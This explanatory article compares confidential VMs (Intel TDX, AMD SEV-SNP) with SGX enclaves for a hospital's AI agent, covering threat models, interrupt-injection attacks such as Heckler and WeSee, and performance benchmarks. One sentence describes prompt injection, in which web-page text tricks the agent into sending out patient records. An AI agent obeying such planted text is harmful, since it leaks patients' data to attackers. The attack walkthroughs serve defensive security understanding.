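# Confidential computing for AI workloads: protected virtual machines (Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP) compared with process-level enclaves

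## What confidential computing is

In confidential computing, a program runs on someone else's computer, and the processor prevents that computer's owner from reading the program's data or tampering with it. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) reserves the term for hardware-based protection that a remote user can check. The consortium is an industry group of chip makers, cloud providers and software developers.

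Confidential computing addresses a gap in ordinary encryption. Encryption has long protected data in transit across a network and at rest on a disk, but it does not normally protect data in use by a program. Ordinary software has to decrypt data before it can add, compare or search it, and the readable copy stays in the server's main memory (DRAM) for as long as the work lasts. *AMD Memory Encryption* (Kaplan, Powell and Woller, 2021), a white paper from the chip maker AMD, points out that an administrator, a piece of software or a hardware probe can pick up passwords and keys from that memory even when every disk is encrypted. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, an article in Communications of the ACM, lists accidental causes of exposure (a bug in the provider's software and a stray crash dump) alongside the dishonest insider, and adds that the customer often has no way of noticing.

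Cryptographic methods can also protect data during computation. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a program compute on data without decrypting it, and secure multi-party computation splits a calculation among several parties so that none of them sees the whole input. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, puts the overhead of these methods at two to four orders of magnitude, which makes them impractical for a large language model that has to answer while a user waits. Confidential computing runs much closer to ordinary speed, but it requires the user to trust a chip maker.

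### A hospital's records agent

Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent to work with its patient records. An agent is a language model run in a loop by a control program. The program sends the model text, the model replies with an action, and the program carries out the action and sends back the result. Staff might ask which patients on a blood thinner have missed a test, and the agent would search the records and draft letters. The hospital has no suitable hardware, so it rents a GPU to run the model and a virtual machine, which is a software-defined computer that shares a physical server with others.

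The agent's control program runs in a Python runtime. It has a shell for executing commands and a headless browser, which is a web browser that a program operates without a window. It searches a document index built from the records, and it holds service credentials, the passwords and tokens that let it into the hospital's other systems. The model has 30 billion parameters, or weights. At 8 bits (one byte) each, they take up about 30 GB of the GPU's own memory while the model runs. Together, these components make up the agent runtime.

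| Secret | Where it lies while the agent works | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Patient records | Main memory; excerpts in GPU memory | The hospital, on its patients' behalf |
| Prompts and answers | Main memory and GPU memory | The hospital and its staff |
| Service credentials | Main memory | The hospital |
| Document index | Main memory and disk | The hospital |
| Model weights, about 30 GB | GPU memory, after passing through main memory | The developer that licenses the model to the hospital |

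The provider operates the machine that holds everything in the table but owns none of it. The index needs the same protection as the records because it contains their text.

### How a host runs its guests

The host is the physical server and the software its operator controls, including the firmware, operating system and hypervisor. The hypervisor creates virtual machines and assigns them memory, processor time and devices. The guest is the software inside a virtual machine, including its own operating system.

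A processor runs these layers at different privilege levels. The diagram in MIT's *Intel SGX* lecture slides shows applications in ring 3, the guest's operating system in ring 0, the hypervisor in ring −1, and a firmware mode beneath them all in ring −2. Traditionally, code at each level has full access to its own level and to every less privileged one. The guest operating system can therefore read the memory of the hospital's Python process, and the hypervisor can read the memory of both, but the Python process cannot read the guest operating system's memory.

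The hypervisor gets much of this reach from page tables. Programs use virtual addresses, and the processor uses a table to find the actual memory location of each page, typically a block of 4,096 bytes. A guest needs two such lookups. For example, when the Python process reads a patient's allergy list on its virtual page 12, a table maintained by the guest operating system translates that to page 40 of the memory the virtual machine appears to have. A second table, the nested page table, which the hypervisor maintains, then translates guest page 40 to page 9,310 of the server's actual memory.

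On an ordinary server, the hypervisor can map page 9,310 into its own address space and read the allergy list. It can also point guest page 40 at another page, so that the agent writes to one place and later reads from another. AMD's slides for a virtualisation developers' conference (2022) list remapping and silent corruption among the attacks that remain possible as long as the host controls this table.

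A hostile hypervisor could also use a device to copy the guest's memory. A network card or GPU moves data in and out of main memory without going through the processor cores, which is called direct memory access (DMA). A unit called the IOMMU translates the addresses that devices use, but the host controls its tables too, so the hypervisor could direct a device to the guest's pages.

Registers are small storage slots inside a processor core that hold the values the current instructions are using, which may include part of an encryption key. Each virtual processor in a virtual machine has its own register contents. When the hypervisor pauses a virtual processor to run something else, those contents go into memory until that processor runs again, and an ordinary hypervisor can read or edit them there.

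A host needs most of these powers to share a machine among customers. Under confidential computing, the hypervisor still decides which guests run and how much memory each gets, but it can no longer access the contents of that memory.

### The basic terms

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose code and data the rest of the machine should be unable to read or change. The Confidential Computing Consortium asks for assurance that data stays secret and that both data and code stay intact, but treats secrecy of the code as optional. For example, in AMD's current design the hypervisor supplies a new virtual machine's initial code and data, so the host can read any password stored in the starting image.

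An enclave is a TEE that covers part or all of one process. The main example is Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX). *Intel SGX Explained* (Costan and Devadas, 2016) describes SGX's aim as protecting a computation on a machine where all the privileged software, including the operating system, may be malicious.

A confidential VM is a trusted execution environment (TEE) that covers a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. Intel's version is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and Intel calls each protected machine a trust domain. AMD's version is Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), whose current form is SEV-SNP. The guest operating system needs some changes, but applications run unmodified.

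The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. Papers differ on what it includes. *Confidential Computing* (Bertani, Caraccio and colleagues) calls the hardware manufacturer the only remaining point of trust, while *Confidential VMs Explained* (Misono, Stavrakakis and colleagues, 2024) also counts the software inside the confidential VM, typically millions of lines of code. The broader definition is the right one for the hospital, because a vulnerability in its own guest operating system can leak records even if the chip is secure.

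A measurement is a cryptographic hash of the code and configuration loaded into a TEE. A hash is a short number computed from a large body of data, and for practical purposes changing any byte produces a different number. The hospital can therefore compute the expected hash from its own copy of the software and compare it with the measurement.

Attestation lets a remote party check, using a hardware-rooted signature, what a TEE is running and on what platform. The signed statement that contains the measurement is the attestation report (Intel calls the remotely checkable form a quote), and whoever checks it before releasing secrets is the verifier. This solves the problem of the starting image because the hospital can boot a virtual machine with no secrets in it, check the report, and only then send the disk key and credentials. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, also wants the decryption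 of sensitive data to be cryptographically tied to attestation, but warns that mature software for this is lacking.

### Memory encryption, and what it leaves open

Confidential VMs rely on an encryption engine in the processor's memory controller, which handles all traffic between the chip and DRAM. The engine encrypts data with AES as it leaves the chip and decrypts it as it returns. The hardware generates a separate key for each confidential VM and keeps it where host software cannot read it. Data in the chip's caches and registers is unencrypted, so the processor must also control access to it there. AMD's chips, for example, tag data with the identity of the VM it belongs to and block all other access.

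The guest has to leave some memory pages shared to exchange data with the network, the disk and the hypervisor. The host can access anything in those pages, so the agent's network traffic and disk still need their own encryption.

This kind of encryption provides confidentiality, so the hypervisor that maps page 9,310 now reads only ciphertext. Integrity, the guarantee that nobody has altered the data, is a separate property. An attacker without the key cannot write a chosen value into the allergy list but can overwrite the ciphertext with junk. The junk decrypts to random bytes, and it is hard to predict how the agent's software would behave after reading them.

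Freshness is the guarantee that a read returns the latest version of the data written. Suppose the allergy list at nine o'clock does not mention penicillin, and at ten a nurse adds it and the agent writes the new list to the same address. A hypervisor that kept a copy of the nine o'clock ciphertext then puts it back. The old ciphertext still decrypts correctly because it was encrypted with the same key for the same address, so the agent drafts a prescription from the outdated list. A checksum stored beside the data would not catch this replay attack if the attacker restored the old checksum too.

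AMD (2020), in the white paper that introduced SEV-SNP, treats replay as one kind of integrity attack and sets a single rule against all of them: when a guest reads a private page it gets the value it last wrote, or else an error. The chip enforces the rule by letting only a page's owner write to it. A hypervisor has to go through the chip's checks, so the rule holds against software. Someone with equipment on the wires between processor and memory does not. Intel (2025), in a technical paper on its own memory protections, separates the cases:

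| Property | Attack by software | Physical attack on memory |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Protected | Partly protected |
| Integrity | Protected | Partly protected in one mode, unprotected in the other |
| Freshness | Protected | Unprotected |

Even confidentiality is only partial in the right-hand column, because encrypting the same data at the same address with the same key always produces the same ciphertext. An observer who watches an address long enough can learn which values recur, and that may be enough to guess the data if it has few possible values, as a yes-or-no field does. The better of the two integrity modes stores a short keyed checksum with every 64 bytes of memory.

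### From SGX to confidential GPUs

Intel released SGX in 2015. It protected against replay attacks (Sarangi, 2024, *SecScale*), but the hardware overhead of its guarantees made large enclaves impractical. In 2021, Intel announced that it would drop SGX from two generations of its processors.

AMD had started from the virtual machine instead. It introduced SEV in 2016, and the first server processors to support it followed in 2017. The original SEV encrypted memory but left the registers exposed. An extension called SEV-ES, also from 2017, encrypted the registers too. Both assumed that the hypervisor might have bugs but was not malicious. AMD described SEV-SNP in January 2020, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Overview* dates it to the third generation of EPYC server processors in 2021. SEV-SNP added the integrity rule and treats the hypervisor as malicious.

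Intel's equivalent, TDX, came more slowly. Intel announced it in 2020, according to Unmitigated Risk, a security practitioner's blog. Misono and colleagues report that Intel offered TDX as a private preview on its fourth-generation Xeon Scalable server processors and made it publicly available with the fifth generation.

These technologies protect the processor's memory, but a model running on a GPU keeps its weights in the GPU's memory. NVIDIA's H100, which shipped with a confidential mode in 2023, extended the protection to that memory. A confidential GPU shields its memory from the host and can attest its state, so the hospital can keep the 30 GB of weights and the patient data in the model's prompts hidden from the provider after they leave the processor.

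## Deciding who the attacker is

A threat model is a written account of what needs protection, who might attack it, what each attacker can do, and which attacks the defender will not try to stop. The hospital has listed its secrets and their owners, and now has to decide what would count as harm to each one. Patient records must stay secret, unaltered and current. The model's developer mainly wants to prevent anyone from copying the weights. Reminder letters have to go out on time, so the agent also has to keep running.

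The hospital then lists the host's powers and who has to stop each one: the chip, the hospital's own software inside the guest, or nobody. AMD treats the host's firmware, hypervisor and device drivers, along with other virtual machines and plug-in devices, as malicious and possibly working together. *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, by Reshetova and Bilbao in the Linux kernel's documentation, does not assume that the host is malicious, but excludes it from the trusted computing base because it contains so much software for an intruder to attack. The list of powers is the same under either assumption, since an intruder who takes over an honest provider's hypervisor gains all of them.

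### What a hostile host can try

The table below draws on AMD's and Intel's white papers and on Kleen and Reshetova's *Intel Trust Domain Extension Linux Guest Kernel Security Specification*, a guide to securing Linux inside a trust domain. "Prevents" means the vendor claims to prevent the attack. AMD asks readers to treat each description in its paper as "a goal that AMD strived to achieve".

| What the host tries | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP |
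|---|---|---|
| Read private memory | Prevents | Prevents |
| Remap a guest page to different memory | Prevents, if the guest never accepts the same page twice | Prevents, if the guest never validates the same page twice |
| Replay an old copy of memory, using software | Prevents | Prevents |
| Read or alter saved registers | Prevents | Prevents |
| Inject interrupts | Blocks processor exceptions; leaves other interrupts to the guest | Offers optional restrictions; otherwise leaves them to the guest |
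| Present a false or malicious device | Leaves to the guest | Leaves to the guest |
| Misreport processor features | Prevents for most values | Offers an optional check |
| Misreport the time | Protects the processor's cycle counter; leaves the date and time of day to the guest | Does not list this threat; the host can supply the counter value |
| Read or alter data in transit to devices | Leaves to the guest | Leaves to the guest |
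| Restore an old disk state | Leaves to the guest | Leaves to the guest |
| Start the guest from altered software | Lets the owner detect it through attestation | Lets the owner detect it through attestation |
| Stop the machine or starve it of resources | Excludes | Excludes |
| Infer secrets through side channels | Mostly excludes | Mostly excludes |
| Tamper with memory hardware while the server runs | Covers simple tampering; excludes replay | Excludes |

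Even some of the "prevents" entries depend on the guest. Under TDX, for example, a host can remove a private page and then add it back. If the guest accepts the page again, the page contains zeros instead of the guest's data, so Linux records which pages it has already accepted. *Confidential Computing with AMD SEV-SNP* (Singh, 2021), a slide deck by an AMD engineer, describes the security of SEV-SNP as "enforced via a combination of hardware and guest software".

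AMD's table of threats, which Rust Digger's *Protections* reproduces, marks interrupt control, truthful processor information, protection for debug registers, and protection against one kind of side channel as optional. Singh lists the first two among the protections without mentioning that they are optional. A hospital choosing SEV-SNP has to ask which optional protections its provider supports and then check that its guest uses them.

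A host can easily restore an old copy of a guest's disk without the guest noticing. The provider could copy the encrypted disk on Monday and put the copy back on Thursday. The copy would decrypt normally, and the agent would search an index that lacks three days of test results. Kleen and Reshetova warn that the usual Linux tools for disk encryption and integrity do not detect such a rollback. They recommend network storage outside the attacker's control and advise against letting the guest swap memory to disk. The hospital could keep the authoritative records on its own systems and have the agent check the index's version against them.

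### What the vendors exclude

Neither vendor promises to protect the guest against denial of service. Intel calls such protection "not a security objective of Intel TDX", and AMD calls a guaranteed running time "not part of any of the SEV technology threat models". A provider has to be able to reclaim its machine from a customer, so no chip is likely to remove the provider's power to stop a guest. If a missed alert could hurt a patient, the hospital needs a monitor running elsewhere that detects when the agent stops responding.

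AMD and Intel differ on which physical attacks they claim to defend against. AMD claims protection for memory chips that someone removes and analyses offline, but it treats "on-line DRAM integrity attacks, such as attacking the DDR bus", which target a running machine, as "out of scope". Intel claims some defence against active tampering, but states that "Intel TDX does not defend against replay of memory through physical attacks."

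AMD writes that side-channel attacks on the processor's internal data structures "are not specifically prevented by any hardware means", and tells programmers to write sensitive code, such as cryptographic libraries, so that it leaks less. AMD also offers no protection against fingerprinting, in which the host works out what software a guest is running from its memory accesses and performance counters. AMD argues that the data is usually more sensitive than the identity of the program. For TDX, *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023), an analysis by IBM researchers, concludes that the threat model "does not cover fault injections or side-channel attacks" such as timing and power analysis. Google excluded attacks that leak memory access patterns from its security assessment of TDX 1.5 but acknowledged the risk.

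### Drivers that used to trust the hardware

Handling the "leaves to the guest" entries is a large job for the guest's operating system. Linux has traditionally guarded against malicious programs and network traffic while trusting the machine it runs on. A driver, the software that operates a device, could assume that the device might be faulty but not malicious. In a confidential VM, the host supplies most of the devices, so the data a driver receives from them may come from an attacker.

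Reshetova and Bilbao distinguish two kinds of hostile input. Malformed input breaks the code that reads it. In AMD's example, the hypervisor understates the size of the processor's save area, a block of memory for storing register contents. The guest may then reserve too little memory, in which case the processor writes past the end of it. Malicious input is well formed but has a harmful value, such as a false time. If the host sets the guest's clock back a year, the agent may accept an expired security certificate or decide that an overdue blood test is not yet due.

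The host can also influence a guest's randomness, because Linux normally gathers some of the unpredictability for its encryption keys from the timing of interrupts, which the host controls. Linux developers therefore made confidential guests wait to start until they have mixed in 256 bits from the processor's random number generator. Kleen and Reshetova recommend that the guest get the time of day from a remote server it can authenticate.

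By Kleen and Reshetova's analysis, device drivers account for more than 95% of the kernel's use of these interfaces. In Linux 5.15 they counted 5,198 places where driver start-up code could take in hostile input. Their main remedy is a filter that allows only a short list of drivers, which developers then audit and test with deliberately bad input. A blocked driver's start-up code can still run, so they also restrict what that code can reach. In early 2023 Intel was still submitting many of the changes to the main kernel, so the hospital should not assume that a standard Linux distribution includes all of these protections.

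### The kernel developers' dispute

Those submissions led to an argument in January 2023, when Reshetova told other kernel developers in the mailing-list thread *Linux guest kernel threat model for Confidential Computing* that the guest no longer trusts the hypervisor, and asked how they wanted to review the consequences. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, called it "frankly, a very funny threat model". He doubted that it was realistic when a hypervisor has so many other ways to interfere with a guest, and asked how a guest could trust anything it read from a disk or network that the host supplied.

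David Gilbert of Red Hat replied that early versions of the technology had been easy to defeat but that TDX and SEV-SNP leave the hypervisor far fewer ways to attack the guest. The guest trusts a processor that can prove it is genuine, but it encrypts what it sends to devices because it does not trust them, and it may stop if something goes wrong. Jiri Kosina of SUSE pointed out that AMD's documentation already treats every external device as untrusted.

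Daniel Berrangé, also of Red Hat, took a middle position. He would not trust the host with confidential data, but he would generally expect its virtual devices to work as specified. He saw defending against malicious devices as possible extra hardening. Gilbert replied that Intel's work was meant to provide that defence.

Berrangé also described ways for a host to get into a virtual machine without exploiting a bug. Cloud machines commonly receive their first login key or password from the host when they start, so a host could substitute its own key. Many systems open a login prompt on any console they find, and the host can see everything typed there.

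Kroah-Hartman had a point about Linux as it stood, because thousands of places in its code had been written without a hostile host in mind. But Berrangé's baseline is too weak for a hospital that worries about a compromised hypervisor. A single exploitable driver can give the host control of the guest's kernel, which can read all of the guest's private memory. At the end of the thread, Reshetova offered to rewrite the threat model in vendor-neutral terms, with AMD's input, and the kernel's documentation now includes the version she wrote with Bilbao.

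### Misleading a guest through interrupts

In two attacks from 2024, a hostile host used interrupts to compromise a guest without reading its memory. An interrupt is a signal that makes a processor stop its current work and run a piece of operating-system code called a handler. A guest needs interrupts from the hypervisor, for example to know when to switch between programs. Each interrupt has a number from 0 to 255, and the lowest numbers are for exceptions, which report events such as a division by zero.

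Schlüter, Sridhara and colleagues (2024), in *Heckler*, used interrupt 128, written 0x80 in hexadecimal. Older Linux programs trigger it to make a system call, a request to the kernel. The handler reads the number of the request from a register called eax and puts the result in the same register. The researchers used this to log in to a confidential VM through OpenSSH, a common remote-login service, with a wrong password:

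1. OpenSSH checks the password, and the checking function returns 0 in eax, meaning failure.
2. The hypervisor injects interrupt 0x80 before the program's next instruction.
3. The guest's kernel treats the 0 in eax as a request for system call 0. Programs are not supposed to make this call directly, so it fails, and the kernel writes the error code −4 to eax.
4. OpenSSH reads eax, takes any value other than 0 as success, and lets the attacker in.

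The hypervisor has to inject the interrupt at the right moment. On SEV-SNP, it marked the guest's code pages as non-executable, so the processor returned control to the hypervisor whenever the guest tried to run code from one of them. The hypervisor could tell from the order of the pages when the password check had finished. AMD excludes this kind of page-level side channel from its threat model, but it helped the attacker break a protection that AMD claims to provide.

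One injection into OpenSSH succeeded 44.71% of the time on average. A similar attack on sudo, the command that gives a user administrator rights, always succeeded. The researchers had limited access to a TDX machine and added a waiting loop to the programs they attacked on it. Their TDX result therefore proves that the harmful interrupt got through, but not that a host could have timed it against unmodified software.

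SEV-SNP also delivered injected exceptions, which TDX blocked in hardware. One Java statistics library discards the newest data when an arithmetic error occurs. Injecting 240 false exceptions stopped it from accepting any new data.

*WeSee* (Schlüter, Sridhara and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack in which the hypervisor makes an SEV-SNP guest copy out its own secrets. The hypervisor cannot read the guest's registers, but some instructions still need its help. When a guest program runs one of them, the processor raises exception 29, known as #VC. The guest's handler copies the necessary registers to a shared page, waits for the hypervisor's reply and copies the answer back. In the attack, the hypervisor injected this exception when no such instruction had run and gave a false reason for it, which the handler did not check. Depending on the reason, the handler copied a secret out to the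 host or wrote the host's chosen value into private memory. By chaining these steps, the researchers stole encryption keys from a web server, disabled a firewall and opened an administrator shell.

Linux developers have since fixed much of this. On TDX, the kernel now checks whether interrupt 0x80 came from outside the guest. On SEV, it turns off the old 32-bit system calls by default. Debian's *CVE-2024-25742* page lists the WeSee flaw as affecting kernels before 6.9. It marks Debian 13 as fixed but the Debian 12 kernel as still vulnerable. *CVE-2024-25743 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, lists kernels through 6.9 as affected by the false arithmetic exceptions.

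AMD's optional interrupt modes could stop the whole class of attack if trusted code inside the guest also filters interrupts. Schlüter and colleagues note that the modes change how interrupts reach the guest but do not specify which ones to reject. Microsoft told the researchers that its Azure confidential VMs use these modes and were not vulnerable, according to the researchers' website (Ahoi Attacks, *Heckler*, 2024).

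Intel and AMD both classified Heckler as a flaw in guest software. This fits their threat models and makes the guest kernel the hospital's responsibility. The hospital should choose a patched kernel, confirm through attestation that the guest is running it, and remove password login from a machine that does not need it.

### What a confidential VM does not contain

A confidential VM protects the guest from the host, but the hospital's own agent can still leak data. If the agent misunderstands a request and emails a patient list to the wrong clinic, the list leaves over a connection the agent had permission to use, even though memory encryption is working. The same can happen if text on a web page tricks the agent into sending the list, an attack called prompt injection.

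A confidential VM does not fix vulnerable software either. An attacker who exploits a bug in the headless browser runs code inside the guest, where the processor decrypts memory for the software running there. Attestation would not reveal the break-in, because the measurement only confirms that the guest started with the browser the hospital chose. The provider cannot scan the guest's memory for malware, since it can read only ciphertext. AMD makes the virtual machine "responsible for protecting itself and its interfaces".

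The hospital should run the agent's shell without administrator rights. A program with enough privileges can undo some of the kernel's safe settings, and Kleen and Reshetova's threat model does not cover programs that read directly from host-controlled devices.

### Four attackers at the hospital's provider

| Attacker | What the attacker can do | What the confidential VM stops | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
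| Curious administrator | Dump memory, copy disks, record network traffic, watch the console | Reading records, prompts or credentials from main memory | The hospital must encrypt disks and traffic, keep records off the console, and refuse login keys supplied by the host |
| Compromised hypervisor | Use every software power in the first table | Reading, remapping or replaying private memory; altering registers | Hostile device input, injected interrupts, old disks, side channels, shutdown |
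| Another tenant | Run code on the same server; attack the hypervisor or the agent's network services | Reading the agent's memory after breaking into the hypervisor | Side channels through shared hardware; bugs in the services the agent exposes |
| Technician with physical access | Remove memory modules or attach an interposer, a board that observes or alters memory traffic | Reading data from removed modules | Attacks on memory while the server runs |

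The table assumes that the model runs on a confidential GPU. The other tenant starts with the least power. For instance, according to Ahoi Attacks, a neighbouring virtual machine cannot carry out Heckler, because an honest hypervisor filters out its malicious interrupts.

The first and last rows may describe the same person. Intel says a trust domain does not have to trust the platform's administrator, but an administrator with a key to the server room can also attempt the physical attacks that Intel excludes. When researchers reported that a privileged attacker with access to the motherboard could compromise SEV-SNP guests, AMD replied in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* that it planned no mitigations because the attack was "outside the scope of the published threat model". The hospital depends on locked rooms and vetted staff to stop the technician, and the provider controls both. If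 the hospital believes the provider might order such an attack, it should keep the records off that provider's servers.

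## Choosing between an enclave and a whole virtual machine

The hospital can protect single processes with SGX enclaves, or the whole virtual machine with TDX or SEV-SNP. An enclave keeps far more software outside the protected boundary, including the hospital's own guest operating system, so a flaw there does not automatically expose the enclave's data. But the agent needs files, a network, a shell, a browser and a GPU, and an enclave has to reach all of them through untrusted software.

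### How an SGX enclave works

SGX sets aside part of main memory for enclaves, called the enclave page cache. The processor encrypts this memory and keeps all other software out of it, including the operating system and the hypervisor. In the original design, which Costan and Devadas analysed, an enclave runs like this:

1. The operating system asks the processor to create an enclave, then copies in the starting code and data page by page. For each page, the processor records which enclave owns it, which virtual address it belongs at, and whether the enclave may read, write or execute it.
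2. The processor adds the pages to a running hash. When the operating system declares the enclave complete, this hash becomes the measurement, and the enclave accepts no more pages.
3. The application calls the enclave with a special instruction. Execution can begin only at entry points that the enclave's developer chose, so an attacker cannot jump to the line just after a password check.
4. Code inside the enclave can use the enclave's pages and the ordinary memory of the surrounding process. Code outside that tries to read the enclave's pages gets meaningless values.
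5. The enclave hands back control with an exit instruction. If an interrupt arrives first, the processor saves the registers in enclave memory and clears them before the operating system runs.

The operating system still maintains the page tables. If it points the enclave's virtual page 12 at the wrong protected page, the processor detects that the address does not match its record and blocks access.

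The operating system also continues to handle input and output and to control whether and when the enclave runs. To read the allergy list from disk, an enclave writes the file's name into ordinary memory and exits. The operating system reads the file into ordinary memory and re-enters the enclave, which copies the contents in, decrypts them and checks that nobody has altered them. The enclave must also check the rest of the reply for malformed values, such as a false file length, just as a confidential VM's drivers do. Network traffic takes the same route.

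### Limits that Intel later relaxed

Early SGX processors protected about 128 MB of memory, part of which held the hardware's own records. The hospital's 30 GB model is more than 230 times as large. An enclave could exceed the limit by paging, in which the operating system moves encrypted pages out to ordinary memory and back, and the processor checks each page when it returns. Language models are close to the worst case for paging because a typical dense model reads all its weights for every token (a word or piece of a word) it generates. The hospital's model would read about 7.3 million pages per token. If each page took 10 microseconds to bring back, one token would take 73 seconds.

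The protected area was small because of how SGX guaranteed freshness. The processor kept a counter for each small block of protected memory and raised it whenever the block changed. The counters were also stored in memory, so further counters protected them, forming a tree whose top stayed on the chip. To restore an old copy of the allergy list undetected, an attacker would also have had to restore every counter above it, including the one on the chip, which they couldn't change. A single read could require several more to check the tree, and protecting more memory required a taller tree.

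Intel dropped the tree for its server processors. It lists up to 1 TB of enclave memory for systems with several Xeon Max chips, roughly 8,000 times the early figure. Intel says the encryption that replaced the tree provides "no integrity or anti-replay protection against attackers with physical capabilities". The processor's access checks still stop software from replaying old memory. But the hospital's worry about a technician with an interposer is no longer a reason to prefer SGX, which lost its original version's main advantage over confidential VMs when Intel dropped the tree.

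Intel also relaxed a limit on code that a program generates while it runs. The original SGX fixed every page's permissions before the enclave started. This is a problem for programs such as a browser's JavaScript engine, which translates scripts into machine code and so has to write to a page and then execute it. A developer could make some pages both writable and executable from the start, but then any bug that lets an attacker write to them also lets the attacker run code. An extension called SGX2 lets a running enclave add pages and change their permissions.

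Python scripts do not have this problem, because the Python interpreter reads them as data. But the measurement does not include scripts that the agent writes or libraries that it loads later. The enclave has to keep its own list of approved libraries and check each file against it, and no list can cover a script the model has just written.

### Limits that come with the design

Code in an enclave cannot make a system call directly. The processor rejects the instruction because it would pass control to an operating system outside the enclave. The program therefore leaves the enclave and returns each time it reads a file, sends or receives a network message, or starts a new process.

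Crossings are slow because the processor has to save the enclave's state and clear cached information on the way out. If one takes 10,000 cycles, a 3 GHz core spends 3.3 microseconds on it. A program that makes 100,000 system calls a second would spend a third of that core's time on crossings. A language model running on the processor is barely slowed, because it does a lot of arithmetic between system calls. The agent's shell, browser and document index make far more system calls.

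Child processes are harder still to support. When an ordinary Linux program starts another, the kernel typically lets the child share the parent's memory and copies a page only when one of them changes it. The kernel cannot do this for an enclave because it cannot read the enclave's pages. Two enclaves also cannot share a protected page, because each page belongs to only one enclave. These limits affect the agent because its shell starts a process for most commands, and modern browsers divide their work among many processes that exchange data through shared memory.

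The agent cannot use the GPU without exposing its data, for a related reason. Devices cannot read enclave memory, so the agent would have to copy prompts and weights into ordinary memory first. Encrypting them there would not help, because an ordinary GPU can compute only on readable data. A confidential GPU would solve that problem, but its driver is part of an operating system kernel, and an enclave has no kernel.

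### What library operating systems made possible

With Intel's original development kit, programmers had to divide an application by hand into trusted and untrusted parts. This is reasonable for a short program that signs messages, but dividing a Python runtime with hundreds of packages would mean rewriting much of the software the hospital wanted to use.

A library operating system avoids most of that work. It is a layer of code inside the enclave that answers an application's system calls, either by itself or by passing them to the real operating system and checking the reply. The best-known example is Gramine, an open-source project. Intel, which helped develop it, says it emulates the Linux kernel so that unmodified Linux applications can run. The user writes a configuration file, called a manifest, that states the enclave's size, its number of threads, the program to start, the files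 to trust and the source of the decryption keys. Gramine then encrypts stored files and handles the crossings into and out of the enclave.

Gramine can start a child process by creating a second enclave, having the two enclaves verify each other, and sending the parent's state over an encrypted channel. This is slow for a small task such as listing the files in a directory. Occlum, another library operating system, keeps all of an application's processes in one enclave and separates them in software. New processes start faster, but the hardware no longer isolates the process that holds the credentials from a compromised browser process. Occlum is also stricter about the format of the programs it accepts.

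Compatibility is the weak point of enclaves. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran language models under Gramine for *Confidential LLM Inference* and found that a system call Gramine does not fully implement can slow a program considerably. They call this a challenge with complex workloads. The hospital's agent is a very complex workload, and its mix of system calls changes with the commands the model runs.

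### Llama 2 in an enclave and in a trust domain

Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich also compared SGX and TDX directly for this kind of work, with hardware and other support from Intel. They ran Meta's Llama 2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, on Intel server processors without a GPU. The main test machine had two 32-core Xeon Gold 6530 processors and 512 GB of memory. The software used AMX, a unit in these processors that speeds up matrix arithmetic, and stored each weight in one or two bytes. The main test used 1,024 input tokens and 128 output tokens.

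The researchers compared four set-ups: Linux running directly on the server ("bare metal"), Gramine with SGX on the same bare-metal server, an ordinary virtual machine, and a TDX trust domain.

| Set-up | Processors used | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary virtual machine | One | 1.82–5.38% |
| SGX with Gramine | One | 4.80–6.15% |
| TDX | One | 5.51–10.68% |
| TDX | Two | 12.11–23.81% |
| SGX with Gramine | Two | Up to 230% |

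On one processor, SGX had slightly lower overhead than TDX, but mostly because it ran without a virtual machine. Compared with an ordinary virtual machine, TDX added only 3.02–7.01% overhead, close to what SGX added to the bare server. The hospital is renting a virtual machine, so it would have the virtualisation overhead either way, and SGX's small advantage would probably shrink or disappear.

On two processors, the gap comes instead from where data is placed in memory. Each processor has its own bank of memory and reaches the other's more slowly, over a link that has to encrypt the traffic. Linux normally tries to keep data near the core that uses it, but SGX presented all the memory as a single pool, so the data could end up entirely in one processor's bank. TDX also did not apply the researchers' memory placement settings, but it lost less performance. Even on a single processor, a setting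 that divides its memory into regions raised the overhead from about 5% to 42%, and the researchers switched it off. Later software may fix these driver weaknesses, but for now it is better to run the model on one processor.

A 30 GB model would fit, but its speed would be limited by memory bandwidth, with encryption having little effect. Each processor in the test machine has eight memory modules that together deliver at most about 307 GB a second. Reading 30 GB of weights for each token takes at least about a tenth of a second, so a single request gets at most about ten tokens a second. That is enough for a chatbot because most people read more slowly, but an agent that writes 500 tokens of reasoning and commands at each of ten steps would need over eight minutes. The hospital rented a GPU to avoid this delay.

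After the first comparison, the researchers continued with TDX alone, partly because it was easier to use for the next experiments. In one, which resembles the hospital's document index, they ran a complete document-retrieval pipeline, including the Elasticsearch search database, inside a trust domain and measured a slowdown of 6–7%. They concluded that TDX is "considerably easier to work with than SGX, especially for complex workloads". However, it had security drawbacks: they had to trust a full Linux system and set up disk encryption themselves, which Gramine does automatically.

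### Splitting a model between an enclave and a GPU

Before confidential GPUs existed, researchers looked for ways to use an ordinary GPU without trusting it. Slalom, the best-known design, keeps the sensitive steps in an enclave and sends the heavy matrix multiplications to the GPU with their inputs disguised.

The disguise works because multiplication distributes over addition. Let x be the private input to a layer of the model, W the layer's weights and r a random mask of the same size as x. The enclave calculates Wr in advance. When a request arrives, it sends x + r to the GPU, which returns W(x + r). The enclave subtracts Wr to get Wx. For example, suppose x is 7, r is 58 and W is 3, and each result is reduced to its remainder after dividing by 100, so that the masked value reveals nothing about x. The GPU receives 65 and multiplies it by 3 to get 195, which leaves 95. The enclave has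 already calculated 3 × 58 = 174, which leaves 74. It subtracts 74 from 95 to get 21, which is 3 × 7.

The enclave can also detect wrong results from a GPU by checking a random combination of the results against a value the enclave prepared earlier. This takes much less computation than repeating the multiplication.

Slalom does not suit the hospital's model well. It exposes W to the GPU, so the provider could copy the weights that the developer wants to protect. A language model also multiplies private values by other private values to compute which earlier words matter to the current one, and the enclave cannot prepare those products in advance. Chrapek and colleagues note that such work used simpler models because language models would have needed extensive changes.

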